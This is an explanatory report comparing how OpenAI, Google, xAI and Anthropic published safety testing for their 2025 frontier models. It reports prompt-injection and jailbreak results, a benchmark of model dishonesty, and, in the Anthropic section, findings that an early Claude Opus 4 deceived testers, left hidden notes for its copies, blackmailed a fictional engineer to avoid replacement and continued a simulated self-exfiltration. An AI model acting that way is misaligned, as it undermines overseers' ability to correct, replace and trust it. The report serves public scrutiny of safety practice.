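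OpenAI wrote that it had carried out "rigorous safety testing", dangerous-capability evaluations and internal reviews before the launch to Pro users. The card has plenty of detail to suggest that this work was serious. For example, OpenAI tested whether hidden instructions on a web page could take control of the model. Before it added safeguards, these attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 4% of text-only cases and up to 18.5% of cases with images. Afterwards, the highest rates were 0.5% and 2.6%.

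Web access also made the product hard to assess. In some hacking challenges, the model could look up a published solution and score well without having the skill. OpenAI therefore made a generous estimate by counting these attempts as successes, and found that the model still fell short of the "high" threshold.

The card does not make clear how much OpenAI knew on 2 February. The company wrote that its work on deep research had shown ways to improve its testing methods, and that it did "further human probing and automated testing for select risks" before it widened access. The card presents the results together, without dates, so readers cannot tell which informed the first launch and which came later. Readers could have told them apart if OpenAI had published a card on 2 February and updated it on 25 February.

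The best remaining defence is that OpenAI published the card before it widened access, as it had promised. A limited release does reduce some dangers. For instance, OpenAI noted that deep research was a poor tool for mass persuasion because it was slow and users could run only a few queries. But limiting the release does little to reduce the danger of biological weapons, because one capable user is enough and anybody willing to pay for the Pro plan could get access.

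Deep research also came out only 13 days after DeepSeek-R1, which makes it a more plausible case of a hurried response than GPT-4.1. But R1 cannot have prompted the whole project, because OpenAI had created new training datasets for it and evaluated it throughout development, which would have been very hard to do in under two weeks. At most, R1 could have led OpenAI to bring the launch forward and postpone the system card.

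## Why did Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card arrive three weeks after the model?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later, on 16 April. OpenAI had taken about as long to document deep research, but Google opened its model to far more people. Google also could hardly argue, as OpenAI did about GPT-4.1, that its model fell short of the frontier. It was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet and, as Nolan and Kahn reported, claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

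Google said the model card was delayed because the model was still experimental. It added that it had tested the model before release and that it publishes a full report only once for each family of models. The documents it published later support some of this, but they don't show whether Google had finished its dangerous-capability evaluations when it released the model to the public.

### From the release to the full report

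Google called the first version Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, dates free public access to 25 March. According to TIME, Google rolled the model out to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, a few days before 3 April. The company wrote on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that a fuller report and model cards were "forthcoming". Google had still published nothing when Fortune ran its story a week later.

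| Date in 2025 | What Google did | Days since first release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 0 |
| 2 April | Promised a model card | 8 |
| 16 April | Published a short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Added dangerous-capability results to the card | 34 |
| 6 May | Released an updated version of the model | 42 |
| 9 May | Updated the card to cover that version | 45 |
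| Second half of June | Published the full technical report | At least 84 |

The last date is approximate. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) places the report in late June. The report covers versions of the model up to one labelled 06-17, and Google's labels give the month and day, so it probably did not appear before 17 June.

The lag is therefore 22 days, 34 days or about 12 weeks, depending on which document counts. 34 days is the fairest figure for judging the most serious risks, because the 16 April card contained no dangerous-capability results.

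Google documented the May version much faster, within three days. Kilpatrick (2025) told developers in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that Google had brought that launch forward by "a couple of weeks". But Google repeated only some of its cybersecurity tests on the new version, and it relied on the March results for the other dangerous capabilities.

### The "experimental" label

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the missing card to TechCrunch on 3 April. In TIME's account of the interview, she said Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the models, and then publishes a card when it launches the production version.

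This policy makes some sense, because developers often change a model after its first release, and a card about a version that is replaced within weeks is of limited use. Google did update Gemini 2.5 Pro after six weeks, and again in June.

However, a release to hundreds of millions of people is not limited in any useful sense. When the card came, it described the model that people had already been using for three weeks, not a more finished one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, gives benchmark scores for the 25 March version. Google confirmed in a footnote to the May edition that the model it had called "Preview" in April was the March "Experimental" one.

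Whether Google broke its promises depends partly on what counts as a release, which the pledges leave unclear. But they make no exception for experimental models, and a model that anyone can use for free is publicly released in the ordinary sense.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also powerful enough for the pledges to apply. In Google's table of results, it beat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on a very hard general exam. On advanced science questions, it beat those models and xAI's Grok 3 when each had one attempt. It trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at fixing real software and GPT-4.5 at recalling facts. Nolan and Kahn judged that the White House pledge "almost certainly" covered it. It clearly met the looser September 2023 wording, because Google called it its most advanced model.

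A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The best argument for this view is that the pledges set no deadline, so Google could publish the report three weeks late and still keep them. But people need to know a model's risks when they start using it, and on this reading a company could keep its promise after most of the exposure to those risks had already happened.

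Google showed in May that it could hold a model back. *Gemini 2.5: Our most intelligent models are getting even better* announced Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for 2.5 Pro. Google wrote that it was "taking extra time" for more frontier safety evaluations and advice from safety experts because the mode was defining the frontier. It had said much the same about 2.5 Pro's capabilities in March, yet it released that model to the public immediately.

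### The longer wait for Gemini 2.0 Flash

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, went without a card for much longer. Google first released it in December 2024, and Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 2.0 Flash, upgraded Trillium TPU generally available* reported at the time that general availability would follow in January. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, about four months after the first release, so the model still had no card when Doshi explained the 2.5 Pro delay in early April.

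The experimental label cannot explain this case, because Google listed 2.0 Flash in the card as generally available, and by Doshi's account a card should have accompanied the production launch.

Google wrote that Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the larger, older Gemini 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks at twice the speed, though it may still have thought the model not capable enough to need a model card right away. The card contained no dangerous-capability results. It showed that 2.0 Flash broke Google's content rules slightly more often than 1.5 Pro when responding to images, although Google said the overall rate remained low.

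Google released 2.0 Flash without a card several weeks before DeepSeek-R1 came out, so R1 cannot have started the practice. R1 could have prolonged the delay, because most of the four months fell after its release on 20 January. Google published the cards for 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro a day apart, with much the same wording. It looks more like Google was working through a backlog than making a decision about one hurried launch.

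Google regarded DeepSeek as a competitor. The April model card for 2.5 Pro compares it with five rival models, including R1. But Gemini scored higher than R1 on all eight tests for which Google gave both results, and its closest competitors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Google did not need to rush to match R1's performance in March 2025, though the card's table does not cover price.

### What the April card left out

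The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is seven pages long, and most of it covers training, hardware and performance. Google gave the results of five automated tests of content safety, tone and instruction-following, all as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the rate at which the model broke content rules in text fell by 3.6%. Google did not publish the rates themselves, so readers could not tell whether the model broke the rules often or rarely.

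Google named its dangerous-capability evaluations in a list of tests but gave no results. It promised a separate report on them "soon". The card does not mention outside testers.

*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) covered the criticism. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a "race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He offered Kahn and Nolan two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests by mid-April, or it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all its users.

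Google's framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets an alert threshold well below each level as an early warning. If a model stays under the threshold, Google expects its next few models to stay under the critical level, so it does not have to repeat every test for each one.

The results came out in stages:

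| Area | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May (March version) | June report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | No result | Below critical level | Below critical level |
| Cyberattacks | No result | Solved 4 of 12 hard challenges; past an alert threshold, below critical level | Solved 6 of 12 hard challenges; past an alert threshold, below critical level |
| Automating AI research | No result | Average score of 0.73, where 1 equals a good human solution; below critical level | Best runs scored 50% to 125% of the best expert solutions; below critical level |
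| Deceiving its overseers | No result | Passed 2 of 5 stealth tests and 2 of 11 tests of situational awareness; below critical level | Same scores; below critical level |

The cybersecurity result was the most important omission. A model reaches the critical level when it can cut the overall cost of a high-impact cyberattack to a tenth or less. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached this level, but that a revision might within the next few months. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Google also reported a warning without the critical level being reached for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a model card passage quoted by ConductAtlas.

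Google's framework does not forbid releasing a model that triggers an alert, so this finding alone does not show that the company should have held the model back. But the public used Gemini 2.5 Pro for 34 days before Google disclosed its dangerous-capability results. Google either ran the tests before 25 March and did not disclose the alert when it released the model, or ran them afterwards and released its most capable model without knowing that it would trigger one.

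The documents do not show which of these happened. Google's statement of 2 April mentioned development tests and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the model's development team use to inform release decisions. It did not mention the framework's tests. Two weeks later, the first card listed those tests among the activities Google had held "prior to release". By 9 May Google had removed that phrase and written that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels.

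An editor could have removed the phrase for style. Still, the May text suggests that Google was relying at least partly on tests of the previous model when it released 2.5 Pro. The alert thresholds are meant to allow this, but the framework also calls for new tests after an exceptional jump in capability. In the June technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google said it ran the full set of tests because 2.5 Pro had improved so clearly on 2.0 Pro, but it did not give their dates.

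Bankston's other explanation, a new publication policy, fits Google's statements better than it fits the dates. Google had already given the model to its free users, and it published the results in late April, before the production launch. The delay may just have been the time needed to write and approve the document. The promise of a report "soon" was accurate, since the results followed 12 days later.

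### One full report for each family

Google's plan to publish a full report once per model family has practical advantages. The models in a family share much of their design and training, and the June report covers four of them, including 2.0 Flash. The report is also much more informative than the April card. It describes attacks that hide an instruction in an email to make Gemini send private information to a stranger. The best attack of one type succeeded in 63.8% of test cases, down from 99.4% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

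The drawback is that some users wait a long time for the full report, which for 2.0 Flash came about six months after the first release. Bankston also worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for versions it had fine-tuned for tasks such as programming or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

Google's figures show that versions within a family can differ. The March and May versions of 2.5 Pro each solved 4 of the 12 hard hacking challenges, which are at the level of an experienced professional. The June report lists 6 solved, a result Google called "surprisingly high". Part of the increase may come from changes in how Google ran the tests, because it counted a challenge as solved if any of many attempts succeeded.

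Frequent updates also cause problems. In the May card, Google corrected its main result for AI research to 0.73, using METR's method of calculation, but the text further down still put the model's average at roughly 10% to 30% of expert performance. Readers could reach very different conclusions about what the model could do. A slower process might have caught the mistake, though outsiders could notice it only because Google had published the details.

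### The lawmakers' letter and testing in Britain

On 29 August 2025, a cross-party group of 60 British lawmakers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised their letter to DeepMind's chief executive, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), and now lists 63 names on its website, some of them from the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies and had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

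The lawmakers argued that Google had deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet could use it. Paragraph VIII of the Seoul text requires companies to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in testing, and the lawmakers accused Google of failing to do so. Fortune had asked Google in April whether the British or American government institute had evaluated the model, and Google had not answered.

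The letter is unfair to Google in saying that a "minimal" card appeared a month after the release. The short card came out after 22 days and a much fuller one after 34. The letter also omits the June report, in which Google devoted a section to outside testing.

The complaint about outside testers is stronger. In the fuller card, Google mentioned "third party external testers" for biological and similar risks but did not name them. In the June report, it wrote that it engages outside experts and "a government body" when a model has new capabilities or performs significantly better, again without naming them. Google did not say in either document whether the British institute had tested this model, though a generous reader could say that its general description of how outsiders take part met paragraph VIII.

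Google answered that question only when the letter came out. Its spokesperson said the company was honouring the Seoul commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI" (the AI Security Institute). But Google also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release on 25 March. The model's other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

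The outside test results that Google published also came too late to influence the first release. They cover the 6 May version, which the testers had for "a number of weeks". The testers could turn off the safety filters and choose their own methods. One group of specialists posed as attackers planning a biological or chemical attack, and found the model's information accurate in many cases but its steps too general to be of real use. Google did not give outsiders the final version to test, and by June it had arranged no outside tests of its Flash models.

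None of this clearly broke the Seoul text, under which companies are to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google likewise told the OECD, in a report on how it applies the G7 code, that it "may use" additional outside evaluators if it needs their expertise. But the main reason to involve a government institute is so that it can warn the company before the launch, and it can't do that if it first sees the model after the public does.

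The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to state who tests each model and when. In its statement to Nolan, Google defended its testing and reporting as transparent but did not define deployment or give a timetable.

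## What did xAI fail to publish for Grok 3?

xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 without a model card, and it still had not published one when it released its next major model, Grok 4, in July. By comparison, Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came three weeks late. xAI was also late with its safety framework. In a draft of 10 February, it said it planned to release an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May, but the final version came out on 20 August.

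The card and the framework are separate matters, but the Seoul commitments, which xAI had signed, bear on both.

### The launch

xAI presented Grok 3 in a livestream late on a Monday night. Its researchers said they had trained it with 10 to 15 times as much computing power as Grok-2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). The written announcement followed two days later. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives scores for mathematics, science, programming and the understanding of images and video, but no results from safety tests. The only reference to safety policy is a sentence near the end, in which xAI mentioned the framework it had released the week before and said it was interested in faster progress on oversight and on resistance to attacks.

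xAI called the release an "early preview" and said the model was still in training. Google used a similar argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it is no stronger here. Paying subscribers to X, Musk's social network, could use Grok 3 at once, and xAI was extending it to all Grok users with usage limits. The company also claimed leading performance on academic tests, so the Seoul commitments clearly covered the model. xAI may have tested Grok 3 for dangerous capabilities, but it gave the public no way of knowing.

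### The draft framework of February 2025

Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, wrote that xAI published the draft in February at the AI Seoul Summit, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, repeated the error. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, and the February 2025 summit was in Paris. The promised frameworks were due by the Paris summit, so xAI produced a document on time, but only a draft.

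The draft is eight pages long and covers two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, xAI (2025) concentrated on events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It proposed six tests of knowledge and skill, each with a maximum score, but it had not chosen the maximums, so it wrote "X%" and added an example.

| Test | Example of a maximum score | Score given for comparison |
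|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions (VCT) | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%, best AI models 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| Repairing laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 50% | Human experts 79% |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | Average expert 38.4% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | Leading model 35% |
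| Hazardous cybersecurity, multiple choice (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |

These examples were strict, since existing AI models had already scored above the suggested maximum in four of the six tests. A capable Grok model could stay within the limits only if xAI trained it to refuse such questions or filtered its answers. xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if the scores stayed within the limits, but low scores achieved through refusals would offer little reassurance if users could bypass the refusals. xAI planned to have its own staff and outsiders attack the safeguards, but it set no standard that the safeguards had to meet.

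The draft was less detailed on loss of control. xAI listed a test of honesty and some measures of whether a model values power or accepts correction, again with placeholder limits, and admitted that its plans in this area were "not yet fully developed". It named no outside testers and did not promise to publish a card, saying only that it "may publish" certain information, including test results after major releases. It also allowed itself to release a model that exceeded a limit if the expected benefits outweighed the risks.

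The largest omission was Grok 3 itself. xAI expected its draft framework to apply to "future models not currently in development", which excluded a model it launched a week later. The framework may have excluded Grok 4 too, because xAI later stated that both models had begun training in about September 2024. If Grok 4 counted as "in development" in February, the draft covered neither major model that xAI released before replacing the draft.

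Two days after the launch, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, issued a press release listing xAI among the companies that had not kept every part of the Seoul promise. xAI (2025) changed very little in a second draft, dated 20 February. It added that Grok could answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was easy to find, for instance through an internet search. The new draft kept the placeholders and the plan to issue an update within three months.

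In May, the same group noticed that xAI had missed its deadline, Wiggers reported. xAI's wording, "We plan to release", was weaker than a promise. A reader counting from the second draft would have expected the update by 20 May, but xAI was three months late whichever date is used.

### Grok 4 and the criticism from rival companies

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, again without a card. Musk said that the model was at doctoral level "in everything". As Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) pointed out, the hour-long demonstration did not mention that an earlier version of Grok had made antisemitic comments the day before and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had said separately that the chatbot was "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix the problem.

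Safety researchers at two competitors objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). He asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. He also pointed to behaviour that xAI had not documented, such as the model's tendency to look up Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

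Boaz Barak of OpenAI named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that usually publish system cards. Futurism quotes him as saying that DeepSeek-R1 "at least sometimes requires jailbreak", which implied that Grok 4 would misbehave without one. Barak was presenting DeepSeek as more careful than xAI, which fits poorly with the view that DeepSeek set the lower standard that American companies then followed.

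Both men worked for competitors, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier. But OpenAI had at least argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, while xAI was advertising Grok 4 as the smartest AI in the world.

xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a card existed or would appear. The nearest thing to a reply came from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, who denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but he gave no results. xAI itself responded only about the model's behaviour. It explained that Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the model's instructions and published the changes.

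### The framework and card of 20 August

xAI published its final framework together with a card for Grok 4, 42 days after the model's launch. The new framework applied to xAI's models generally, and its section on biological and chemical weapons was much more specific than the draft. xAI (2025) listed five steps towards such a weapon, such as getting round controls on the supply of materials, and said that it used automated filters to block detailed help with them. It set a limit as well. Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal test developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

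Other parts were weaker than in the February draft. xAI no longer gave maximum scores for the six tests, even as examples. In the draft, it wrote that it "would immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies if it learned of an imminent and seriously harmful event. In the final version, it wrote that it "may notify" them if it judged this warranted. xAI still said only that it "may publish" test results.

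According to the card, Grok 4 almost never answered harmful questions, even when users tried jailbreaks. About a week after the card appeared, one critic asked the public model for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, and it complied. It later stopped doing so. The test was informal, but xAI had said it blocked exactly this kind of request. The critic also noticed that xAI had quietly removed a reference to the UK AI Security Institute as the outside tester of Grok 4's hacking skills, though it still cited the result.

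xAI also described the public use of Grok on X as a way to find risks, because the company could watch the model's answers and react quickly. Monitoring of this kind is useful after a launch. It can't replace a test beforehand, as the antisemitic posts in July had shown, and it is unlikely to reveal a private conversation about pathogens.

### The limit on dishonesty

The August framework had a single numerical criterion for loss of control. xAI would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK was below 50%.

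MASK compares a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question, and counts a lie if the two conflict. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo whose job is to attract visitors, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no when asked neutrally, it has lied.

Critics thought this had little to do with losing control of an AI system. The usual fear is that a model will pursue its own goals and conceal them. Such a model might answer honestly throughout a test so that the company would release it, and it would then score well on MASK. A model that invents mammoths because its instructions push it towards a sale has a different fault, closer to excessive obedience.

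They also thought the limit far too generous, because answers that are not lies include refusals and evasions as well as honest replies. Grok 2 had lied in 63% of cases and answered honestly in only 14%. A model that lied in 49% of cases and was honest in 14% would meet xAI's criterion.

xAI had some defence. xAI acknowledged that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and said it planned to add other thresholds. A published number also lets outsiders check whether a company keeps to its policy, which vague wording does not.

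About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, and reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% in its model card. xAI did not directly acknowledge that this was over the limit and argued instead that the result was not a serious concern, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The criterion had no exception for programming models, but the framework did allow, in general terms, that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risk shown by one benchmark. xAI could therefore release a model that failed the test and still claim to be following its framework.

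xAI had at least begun to publish model cards more regularly. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, describes that model's safety testing as "largely similar" to that of Grok 4.

On 30 December, xAI (2025) issued a new framework, which it said complied with California's law on frontier AI transparency. The framework adopted the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, and added periodic audits by the staff responsible for each risk. It kept both numerical limits and the statement that xAI "may publish" results. xAI later dropped the limit on dishonesty. In the version effective from 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) wrote that it would release a model only if it judged the risks acceptable, but it set no MASK score for making that judgment.

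### Earlier Grok models

xAI had published a model card before Grok 4's. *Announcing Grok* (2023), which introduced Grok-1 that November, referred readers to a model card for technical details. That card is a single short table. In it, xAI warned that the model could make things up and that people should review its work, and mentioned that early testers had done some adversarial testing. The card gave no results from that testing and did not mention dangerous capabilities, although xAI had said in the announcement that it would work towards safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use".

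Grok-2 is more telling because xAI released it in August 2024, less than three months after signing the Seoul commitments and five months before DeepSeek-R1 appeared. xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) claimed "frontier capabilities" and compared the model with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but included no model card or safety results. The security features it described, such as multi-factor authentication, were for developers' accounts. The Grok 3 announcement six months later followed the same pattern, and also used the word "beta" and described the model as an early preview.

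DeepSeek therefore did not start xAI's habit of launching models without safety results. R1 also did not prompt the development of Grok 3, which by xAI's account began training about four months before R1 came out. R1 could still have affected the launch date, since xAI released Grok 3 four weeks after R1 and said the model was still in training. But xAI did not cite R1 as a reason in its announcement, and it had previously released Grok-1 after two months of training, calling it a "very early beta product."

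xAI was certainly aware of DeepSeek. In the Grok 3 announcement, xAI compared its model with DeepSeek-V3, which scored 59.1% on advanced science questions against Grok 3's 75.4%. In the August framework, xAI cited DeepSeek's paper on R1 when it explained why it tried to stop others from copying its models' reasoning. That is a concern about protecting xAI's technology, and it offers no explanation for a missing card.

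## Did Anthropic behave differently under the same pressure?

Anthropic published system cards on launch day for both of its main releases that spring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, a week after Grok 3, with a 43-page card. Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 followed on 22 May with a joint 123-page card. Both cards contain results from dangerous-capability evaluations, and the American and British government institutes tested the models before release.

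Anthropic is therefore the natural company to compare with OpenAI, Google and xAI. But its testing also had gaps, and it loosened a security rule eight days before the May launch.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation lag | 0 days | 0 days |
| Plans to acquire a biological weapon, average score without and with the model | 24% and 50% (outside participants) | 25% and 63% |
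| Long virology tasks | 69.7% | 83% and 72% |
| Public hacking challenges (Cybench) | 15 of 34 | 22 of 39 |
| Safeguards at launch | Level 2 | Level 3, as a precaution |

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out safeguards in numbered AI Safety Levels. At level 2, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and protects its weights against opportunistic theft. A model needs level 3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below that threshold, the policy requires Anthropic to treat the model as having crossed it.

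The most demanding test in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gave people 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Access to Claude multiplied the average score by about 2.1. Anthropic had judged that the risk would be acceptable up to a multiple of 2.8, and that a multiple of five would add significant risk. Every plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

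Other results were less clear. The model scored 69.7% on a long virology task. Anthropic would have ruled out a need for level 3 if the score had been below 50%, and confirmed one if it had been above 80%. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's warning level of 27. It solved 13 of 23 easy hacking challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones. Anthropic did not run the hardest challenges because the model had done too poorly on the medium ones.

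Anthropic kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet at level 2 after drawing on the government institutes' analysis. It also sped up its work on filters and monitoring and warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need level 3. In *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the card "a refreshing change from many recent releases".

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

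Anthropic repeated the weapons-planning trial for the May launch, and the results in its *System Card* (2025) were more worrying. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Deloitte had since changed its marking scheme, under which the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53. Opus 4 also scored 83% on one of two long virology tasks, above the level that counted as evidence for stricter safeguards.

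The trial result of 2.53 was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, so the company could have argued for keeping Opus 4 at level 2. It decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger and released Opus 4 under level 3, the first time it had used that level. Sonnet 4, with an increase of 1.70 times, stayed at level 2.

Anthropic described two sets of level 3 measures. The first makes the model harder to misuse. Separate AI systems check users' requests and the model's answers as they appear, and block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also pays people who find ways around these filters. The second set protects the weights with more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. The weights are so large that, under this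 limit, a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be easier to detect.

These measures are not meant to stop every jailbreak or to address other kinds of misuse, which are left to other defences. But in the safety tests, the new filters blocked all the harmful biology answers that Opus 4 had given without them.

That spring, o3 also came close to OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology, and Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered Google's early warning for cyberattacks. The companies define their thresholds differently, so this does not prove that Anthropic was more cautious on the same evidence. But Anthropic applied the stricter rule before it knew whether the rule was necessary.

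The precaution also let Anthropic launch Opus 4 without first determining whether the model had crossed the threshold. This was possible because Anthropic had begun the work early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started putting the standard in place for future models even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need it.

### Apollo's advice on an early version

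Apollo Research tested an early version of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception and found that it used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading programs, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and that the model could not cause a catastrophe, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy this version "either internally or externally".

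Anthropic had seen similar behaviour itself. It attributed most of the problem to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it then largely corrected over several rounds of further training. One correction was to restore training data it had accidentally left out. Anthropic also pointed out that Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests, which few ordinary users would do.

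This explanation is plausible, but Apollo did not repeat its tests on the final model. Anthropic concluded from its own tests of similar situations that the released version behaved roughly like its other models. A reader of an online article about the launch called the decision not to bring Apollo back "a strange choice". OpenAI had left a similar gap with o3, for which METR's published results described earlier checkpoints.

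Still, the card is hard to dismiss as marketing. The public knows about Apollo's advice because Anthropic printed it there. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it, and did so in 84% of runs even when the test emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model no other way to avoid replacement.

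### Gaps in Anthropic's testing

METR said it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, less than half the 15 days it spent on o3 and o4-mini. Deloitte's specialists spent three days trying to get dangerous help from each generation of Claude. Anthropic gave no dates for the government institutes' tests in either card and did not publish the institutes' findings, whereas OpenAI summarised the findings of METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs in the o3 card.

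Anthropic's own policy sets a fairly quick pace, with comprehensive testing and the decision that follows ideally finished within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make that decision after a second internal team has critiqued the test report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to account.

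Anthropic left some testing unfinished at launch. It did not repeat the weapons-planning trial on the final version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it checked that the automated scores were similar. It was also still testing that model for sabotage and promised to publish the results later. For Opus 4, it left out one of 40 public hacking challenges because of "infrastructural and timing constraints", which is a trivial omission.

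More seriously, when testers told Opus 4 that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, the model would generally continue the escape. Anthropic added a remedy only "very late in training", so the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. The company argued that the danger was not immediate, because Opus 4 rarely began such an attempt and Anthropic's security could stop a model of that ability. A longer schedule might have given Anthropic time to fix the problem.

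The card also contained some wrong figures from a programming test. A later edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) lists a correction to them dated 2 September, more than three months after the launch. The company had first published the right figures in August.

Anthropic did not clearly do better than OpenAI on fine-tuning. Its policy required at least basic fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Like OpenAI, it tested "helpful-only" versions, but according to Adler it had not promised to test versions fine-tuned for specific tasks.

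### Changes to Anthropic's promises

Level 3 security must protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees. Before 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders and called the change "a minor revision".

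The change looks less minor given that Anthropic counts an insider as sophisticated if that person has access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. Outsiders do not know how many employees this covers. It could include much of the technical staff, and criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic answered that stolen weights add little to the danger of amateurs making weapons. That may be right for level 3's present purpose, but somebody might steal the model for another reason and then let it spread.

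The timing suggests Anthropic might not have met the old requirement when it launched Opus 4. No public evidence settles this, and Anthropic may have met the requirement with temporary measures that were too expensive to maintain. Either way, the episode resembles OpenAI's revision of its framework the day before it released o3, though Anthropic at least recorded its change in a public version history.

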